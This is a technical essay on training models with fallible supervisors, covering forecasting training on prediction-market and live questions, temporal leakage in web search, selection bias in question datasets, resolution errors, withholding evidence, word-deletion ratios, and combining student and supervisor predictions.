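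In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. They hid the market's prices and chose questions on which the market was still undecided. Training cut the calibration error by 31%, and the model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 (lower is better). But comparisons like this need a baseline, because both models scored worse than always answering "50%", which scores 0.25. The market's own prices scored 0.189. Training can therefore improve a weak forecaster, but these results don't show it outperforming a crowd of human forecasters.

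### A live version

The studies above used events that had already happened, so they had to hide the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains on events that haven't happened yet. Every day, the system collects about 2,000 possible questions from 72 websites, filters them, and keeps 500 spread across different subjects. One example asks whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a certain day.

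At 20:00, the student searches the web at least once for each question and gives a probability. The system stores the full record of each attempt. At 20:30 the next day, it looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier penalties and updates the model. Most training software is designed to receive a reward immediately, so Han and colleagues had to modify theirs to wait a day.

Three small models, with three to eight billion parameters, were trained for eight days. The version saved on each day was then tested on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day.

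Training on outcomes that resolve after the prediction is the strictest form of separation by time, because no one can leak an outcome that doesn't exist yet. However, the student could look up prediction-market prices. Afifi and colleagues found that when models can see these prices, they all converge on them and none reliably beats them. The training in FutureWorld may therefore have partly taught the models to find and copy a crowd's opinion. The outcomes still penalise the student for copying a wrong price, so this differs from learning a supervisor's mistakes, but it makes the results weaker evidence of the student's own judgement.

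### Information from after the date

Training on past events is faster, but the student's view may contain information from after its supposed date. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the model's inputs from leakage through its weights.

Search engines are a major source of the first kind. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google and DuckDuckGo searches restricted to pages from before a given date. At least one page contained important later information for 71% of nearly 400 questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% and 55%, respectively. Forecasts had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.24 when based on clean pages and 0.10 when based on pages with serious leaks. That apparent improvement is larger than the one from training in *Future-as-Label*.

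Some pages had changed since their stated date, and others had the wrong date or displayed links to newer stories. The absence of information could also be a clue to the outcome. Removing pages that mention later events solves only part of the problem, because the search engine also uses current information to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

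A safer approach is to search a fixed archive. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites, up to a month before each question's resolution date. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave models a tool for reading past revisions of Wikipedia pages.

None of this removes what the model has already learned. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to read a 2021 statement from the US Federal Reserve. If the model was trained on later commentary, it can recall that inflation rose instead of inferring from the statement that it will. A stated knowledge cutoff is a rough guide, since developers may add newer material in later stages of training. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date instead, because the model can't have been trained on anything later if the developer never changes the weights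 after release.

In all these cases, the label is correct but the student's input contains the answer, so the student learns to look for answers that won't be there when it makes a real forecast. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues first selected had the answer in the question text. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, while training on the same number with these leaks removed made it better.

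### Which questions get into the training set

Correct labels can still mislead if the outcome affects which questions are included. Suppose a question has a chance k₁ of being included if the answer turns out to be yes, and k₀ if it turns out to be no. Among the included questions, the share with the answer "yes" is

k₁η / (k₁η + k₀(1 − η))

Writing questions from later news creates a gap between k₁ and k₀, because journalists mostly report what happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a generated question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. If such an event has a 2% chance, and questions about it enter the dataset 90% of the time when it happens (k₁) and 1% of the time when it doesn't (k₀), the student will learn to forecast about 65%.

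Paleka and colleagues tested how easy it is to exploit such patterns. They trained a small 2021 model on four-choice questions that other researchers had generated from news, and gave it no articles to read. It answered up to 80% of new questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. It had apparently learned how people write questions about things that happened. In *Future-as-Label*, the questions come from articles published before the event, so this problem shouldn't arise in the same form.

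Keeping only resolved questions can also give away answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher collecting resolved questions in 2025 could have included this one only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

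FutureWorld drops a question if it can't find the outcome at the scheduled time. Over five days, this happened to an average of 35.65% of questions. Some sources were slow to publish, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Dropping questions doesn't bias the training data if a question is equally likely to be dropped whatever its outcome. Suppose, though, that the system finds the outcome for 90% of events that happen and only 50% of those that don't, perhaps because sources are less likely to report that an event didn't happen. Among the remaining questions, events with a 30% chance of happening will then appear to happen 44% of the time.

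If the ratio k₁/k₀ is the same for every question, the student's forecasts are too high or too low but still rank events correctly. If the ratio varies with the subject, the ranking can be wrong too. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the dropped outcomes might become available later. Looking up a sample of them a week later would show whether they differ from the ones that were kept.

### Mistaken resolutions

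Someone or something still has to decide what happened, which can reintroduce a fallible supervisor. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of resolving questions, and note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled bets wrongly or controversially.

Even random errors in recorded outcomes matter for forecasts near 0 or 1, where the log score penalizes errors most. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly in each direction, an event with a 1% chance will be recorded as happening 5.9% of the time. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 5% errors, a forecaster who knew every true chance would get a better log score by never forecasting below 9% or above 91%.

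Turtel and colleagues argue that their resolver's mistakes only add noise, because it doesn't see the student's forecasts. This prevents the student from influencing the resolver, but the mistakes may still depend on the question, which the student can see. For example, a resolver that records "no" whenever it finds no report will miss some events in countries with few English-language newspapers, and the student will learn to underrate the chance of events there.

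Turtel and colleagues discard unclear cases, which should remove some of these mistakes but can also change which questions are included. FutureWorld uses a separate procedure for each source and, where possible, reads outcomes from structured data. This relies less on a model's judgement, but it works best for routinely recorded quantities such as temperatures and prices.

### Questions that never resolve

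Supervisors are weak at many judgements that no later event will settle, such as whether an essay is good, a policy is fair or an argument is sound. Advice is also difficult to check against outcomes. If someone follows a recommendation to close a factory, nobody will observe what would have happened if it had stayed open.

Training the student to predict whether a panel will approve of the essay next month, or whether the factory's owner will be pleased with the advice in a year, would teach it to predict people's opinions, including their mistakes. Those questions do resolve, but the outcomes would again depend on the supervisor's cues.

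Other questions resolve too late to be useful for training, such as whether a bridge design will last 50 years. Chandak and colleagues train on past events because they consider waiting for new ones too slow. But if training uses only events from after a model's release, the available period is short. Paleka and colleagues note that it's getting shorter, since developers release models more often and with more recent knowledge. The remaining questions are mostly about the near future, and success on them may not carry over to longer forecasts. The questions also cover a narrow range of subjects. In Afifi and colleagues' training set, 40% of questions were about politics and 34% about cryptocurrency and finance.

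Training on questions that resolve might also improve a student's judgement on questions that don't. Chandak and colleagues found that their model became better calibrated on three standard tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, none of which involved forecasting. Its forecasts about events as late as 2028 also contradicted one another less. These results are encouraging, but the three tests all have known answers, and consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

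## Information lost against supervisor bias removed

When no later event will settle a question, the student has to learn from the supervisor's labels. In the news example, withholding the evidence hides the misleading outlet from the student, but it also hides the research findings, which settle 60% of the claims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the supervisor is wrong and how much the student can learn from the text alone.

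### The break-even rule

Suppose first that students have unlimited data and capacity. A student that sees everything then copies a deterministic supervisor exactly, including its error rate. A student with a separated view, once someone has corrected its cut-off, ends up with the best rule available from that view. This rule answers "true" whenever η is above one half, and its error rate is

R(V) = average of min(η(v), 1 − η(v))

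Withholding evidence improves accuracy when R(V), the unavoidable error of the student's view, is lower than the supervisor's error rate. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, a view with 12% unavoidable error gains 8 percentage points of accuracy, and a view with 30% loses 10.

To see where the gain or loss comes from, we can compare both students with the best rule that uses the text and the evidence together. In the news example, that rule accepts the research finding where there is one, and otherwise ignores the outlet and goes by the text. It errs only on the 40% of claims that the supervisor didn't research, so its error rate is 0.4 × R(V). (This assumes that the choice of which claims to research is unrelated to the text.)

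| | Clearer texts | Vaguer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, and the student that sees everything | 20% | 20% |
| Best rule from the text alone | 12% | 30% |
| Best rule from text and evidence together | 4.8% | 12% |
| Bias removed (first row minus third) | 15.2 points | 8 points |
| Information lost (second row minus third) | 7.2 points | 18 points |
| Net effect of withholding | +8 points | −10 points |

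R(V) is an average over the texts, so a few very vague ones may not matter. If clear texts leave a 5% chance of error and vague ones leave 40%, withholding is better as long as more than 57% of the texts are clear.

With unlimited data, hiding only the outlet and leaving the research notes in the student's view doesn't avoid the loss. On researched claims, the finding already predicts the label perfectly. On the others, the student can predict the label no better than chance. Training therefore doesn't teach the student to read the text, and the student is wrong about half of the unresearched claims, or 20% of all claims.

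### Comparing with a real student

Real students copy imperfectly, so a full-view student, which sees everything, may do better than its supervisor. The separated student should then have to beat the full-view student's measured error, which can be much harder than beating the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time and a student trained on correct answers would be wrong 4% of the time. A full-view student that recovers half of this gap, as GPT-4 typically did on language tasks in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, is wrong 12% of the time, and one that recovers 80% is wrong 7.2% of the time. A separated student whose view leaves 12% unavoidable error would at best tie with the first and would lose to the second.

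More training data can change the comparison, because a full-view student may learn more of the supervisor's errors while the separated student keeps improving. In *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023), the upper bound on a noise-blind student's excess error includes a term proportional to the noise rate. More data does not remove this term, although it can be zero in special cases.

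Both students have to answer the same cases, because a supervisor that abstains may have labelled only the easy ones. For example, the seed rule of Dong and colleagues labelled only 7,671 of the 17,871 posts in the five-topic newsgroup data, so its error rate is weak evidence of how hard the other posts are.

Measuring the students' errors also requires some correct answers. Suppose the experimenter checks 500 random cases, and on 15% of them only one of the two students is right. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then about √(0.15/500), or 1.7 percentage points. She would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points, and could easily miss a smaller one.

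### Bounds on the information lost

Sridharan and Kakade, in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, give a general limit on the cost of seeing only one view. It uses the conditional mutual information I(Y; W | V), which is how much the evidence W would reduce uncertainty about the truth for someone who already knows V. For errors, or any other loss between 0 and 1, they prove that

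R(V) − R(V, W) ≤ √I(Y; W | V)

where the information is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The proof compares the probabilities someone would give after seeing both views with those they would give after seeing V alone. If the two sets of probabilities are close on average, acting on one instead of the other can't cost much.

The bound can be far above the actual loss. Suppose every text in the news example leaves a claim either 12% or 88% likely to be true. The remaining uncertainty is 0.37 nats per claim, and the evidence removes all of it 60% of the time, so I(Y; W | V) is 0.22 nats. The bound is therefore 47 percentage points, but the actual loss is 7.2. The bound alone would guarantee that withholding is better only if the information were below 0.152², or about 0.023 nats, which is roughly a tenth of its value here. The bound is therefore useful mainly for evidence that adds almost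 nothing to what the student already sees.

Sridharan and Kakade assume that each view adds little information about the answer beyond what the other provides. This differs from assuming that the views are independent given the truth. Both conditions hold in Blum and Mitchell's theorem, where either view alone determines the answer, so the other adds nothing. But if the student's view leaves some doubt, informative evidence that is independent of it given the truth always adds something. In that case, the same independence that prevents the student from learning the supervisor's errors guarantees that withholding the evidence loses some information, although the loss may be too small to change any answers.

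A related trade-off appears in computer vision. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, studied networks that learn without labels by recognising which pairs of views come from the same image. They describe three possibilities:

- If the views share too little, the network misses information that the later task needs.
- If they share exactly what the task needs, the network learns that and nothing else.
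- If they share more, the network also learns irrelevant details, which can make it worse on new images.

In one experiment, Tian and colleagues used two 64-pixel squares from the same photograph as the two views and gradually moved them apart. Accuracy on two sets of test images rose, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels, and then fell. When they split images by colour channel, accuracy kept rising as the shared information fell, so that experiment showed only the rising part of the curve.

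For a student of news claims, house style would be an irrelevant detail shared by the text and the supervisor's evidence. However, Tian and colleagues had no fallible supervisor, and they used labelled images to test what their networks had learned. Their results suggest that there is a best amount of overlap, but they don't show where it lies when the labels are biased. They also found that the best views depend on the task. For example, a network that ignores the time of day is useful for recognising dogs but not for telling the time.

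### How many words to delete

Random deletion makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose a document contains n_s seed words, which produced its label, and n_c other words that suggest its true topic. If each word has a chance p of deletion, the chance of removing every seed while keeping at least one useful word is

p^n_s × (1 − p^n_c)

The first factor rises with p as the supervisor's evidence disappears, and the second falls as the student's information disappears with it. Dong and colleagues show that the product is highest at

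p* = (n_s / (n_s + n_c))^(1/n_c)

For AG News, a collection of short news items, they estimate that a typical document has 27 useful words. With one seed word, the best deletion ratio is (1/28)^(1/27), or about 0.88:

| Deletion ratio p | Seed removed | At least one useful word kept | Both | Useful words left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | almost 100% | 50% | 13.5 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 99.8% | 80% | 5.4 |
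| 0.88 | 88% | 97% | 85% | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 75% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 24% | 24% | 0.3 |

The penalty rises slowly for deleting too little and steeply for deleting too much. Choosing the ratio is easier for longer documents. The 26-topic New York Times articles have about 467 useful words each, so the best ratio is 0.99 and the chance of success is 98%. A short film review has about 13 useful words, which gives a best ratio of 0.82 and a 76% chance of success.

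Dong and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with the deletion ratio. As the formula predicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the ratio increased. It peaked at a ratio of around 0.9 or higher for most datasets, and at a somewhat lower ratio for the two with short texts. The formula matches these results well considering that it simply counts every word as useful except stop words such as "the" and "of".

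The formula also treats one useful word as being as good as twenty, which makes the best ratio look too high. A student that needed at least three of the 27 would do best with a ratio just under 0.8. The formula ignores proxies too, which probably makes the best ratio look too low. It counts a post about car options as a success if "windows" is gone and "seats" remains, although "seats" may still help to predict the wrong label. The measured peak isn't enough to separate the two effects.

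### Giving the evidence back

Some of the lost information may be recoverable after training. The simplest way is to train the student on the restricted view and then show it the whole input when it is used. Dong and colleagues found "a minor gain" when their model scored documents with the deleted seed words restored, compared with scoring the edited documents.

This method can be used without knowing the supervisor's error rates, but the student must already have learned what the restored words mean, because it gets no training on them for this task. BERT learned in pretraining to associate "hockey" with sport, so restoring the word can help. A student that had never learned what an outlet's name implies would gain nothing from seeing it, and one that had learned to treat famous names as a sign of reliability might use it badly.

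Restoring the text is riskier after random deletion. At a deletion ratio of 0.88, a single seed word remains in 12% of the training documents, where it predicts the supervisor's label very well. A capable student could learn the seed rule from those documents and then apply it to every document once the full text is restored.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) describes a more careful method for features whose meaning changes between settings. The restricted model's labels are used to train a second model on the features that the first one ignored. In the paper's main example, the shape of a handwritten digit indicates the right class 75% of the time in every dataset. Colour is a better guide, but the colour that indicates each class varies between datasets. The first model labels the digits in a new dataset by shape alone, and the second learns from those labels what the colours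 mean there. If shape and colour are independent given the right class, the combined predictor approaches the best possible one as the amount of unlabelled data grows, even if shape is only slightly better than chance.

This is the co-training theorem with the roles reversed, so in the news example the student would label claims for a model that sees the supervisor's evidence. Take the vaguer texts, where the student is wrong 30% of the time, and suppose half of the claims are true:

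| Supervisor's evidence | Claims that are true | Claims the student calls true |
|---|---|---|
| Research found the claim true | 100% | 70% |
| Research found the claim false | 0% | 30% |
| No research, reputable outlet | 50% | 50% |
| No research, disreputable outlet | 50% | 50% |

The second model learns from the last column that the research matters and the reputation doesn't. Correcting for the student's 30% error rate lets it also learn that the research is always right. Combining the second model's probabilities with the student's gives an error rate of 12%, compared with 20% for the supervisor alone and 30% for the student alone. This is the lowest error rate that the text and evidence allow.

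The second model must see only the evidence, because if it could also read the text, it could match the student's answers perfectly without learning anything about the evidence. The method also needs the student's error rates, unlabelled claims with their evidence, and the same kinds of evidence for each new claim. Most importantly, all the evidence the second model uses must be independent of the text given the truth, whereas the original design needed this only for the supervisor's label. For example, if the student has learned to recognise reputable outlets from their prose, the second model will learn from its answers that reputation matters.

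### Combining the student with the supervisor

If the evidence isn't available but the supervisor can still label new cases, its label can be combined with the student's probability. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use Bayes' rule for this. Suppose the student gives a 60% chance of "yes", and a supervisor with α = β = 0.2 says "no". The chance that the answer is yes is then

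(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 27%

If the supervisor says "yes", the chance rises to 86%.

The calculation requires the supervisor's two error rates, calibrated probabilities from the student, and student and supervisor outputs that are independent given the truth. A student that can't see the supervisor's evidence should come closer to this independence than one that sees everything. If the student has copied the supervisor, the formula counts the same mistake twice, as if the second instance confirmed the first.

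Calibration matters because a noise-blind student's scores never go above 0.8 when α = β = 0.2. If the supervisor says "no", putting a score of 0.8 into the formula gives exactly 50%, so the noise-blind student can never overrule this supervisor, however strong its evidence. A student using the corrected probability overrules a "no" whenever η is above 80% and a "yes" whenever η is below 20%.

This also means that combining the two improves accuracy only if the student is more certain about some cases than others. If the student has a 30% chance of error on every text, the best answer is always the supervisor's, and the error rate stays at 20%. If the student instead has a 5% chance of error on half of the texts and 45% on the other half, it is wrong 25% of the time and fails the break-even test, but it can still improve on the supervisor's accuracy when the two are combined. Following the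 student on the clear texts and the supervisor on the vague ones lowers the error rate to 12.5%.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on images that people had classified:

| Images | Human error | Model error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, small photographs | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H, distorted photographs | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

The method could beat both the person and the model after learning the error rates and the calibration from as few as ten correctly labeled images. Another version needed no correct labels, but it needed more human-classified images. It estimated everything from the pattern of human answers and model probabilities, so it depends even more on independence. Using the model's plain answers instead of its probabilities worked much less well, and a vote between two plain answers can never be more accurate than the better of the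 two.

These models had learned from correct labels, unlike a student that has only its supervisor's labels, so their mistakes probably resembled the human mistakes less than a typical student's would. Kerrigan and colleagues also tested only on images, and they caution that the gains may not carry over to tasks such as answering questions about text.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried a simpler combination on a task closer to the news example. They used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which careful human raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the most common one. When its confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority vote of ordinary human raters instead.

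The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, the human vote on 80.6%, and the combination on 89.3%. All of the improvement came from the 280 sentences with low confidence, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. This method needs no error rates for the human raters, but choosing the threshold requires some sentences with known correct answers. Jain and colleagues chose theirs on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain of 1.6 points may be a slight overestimate.

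They also gave the human raters some help from the AI on the difficult sentences. Showing them only its search results and selected quotations raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When the raters could also see the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. That makes their errors more like the AI's, so there is less to gain from combining the two sets of ratings. The quotations also stopped helping once the raters had more practice.
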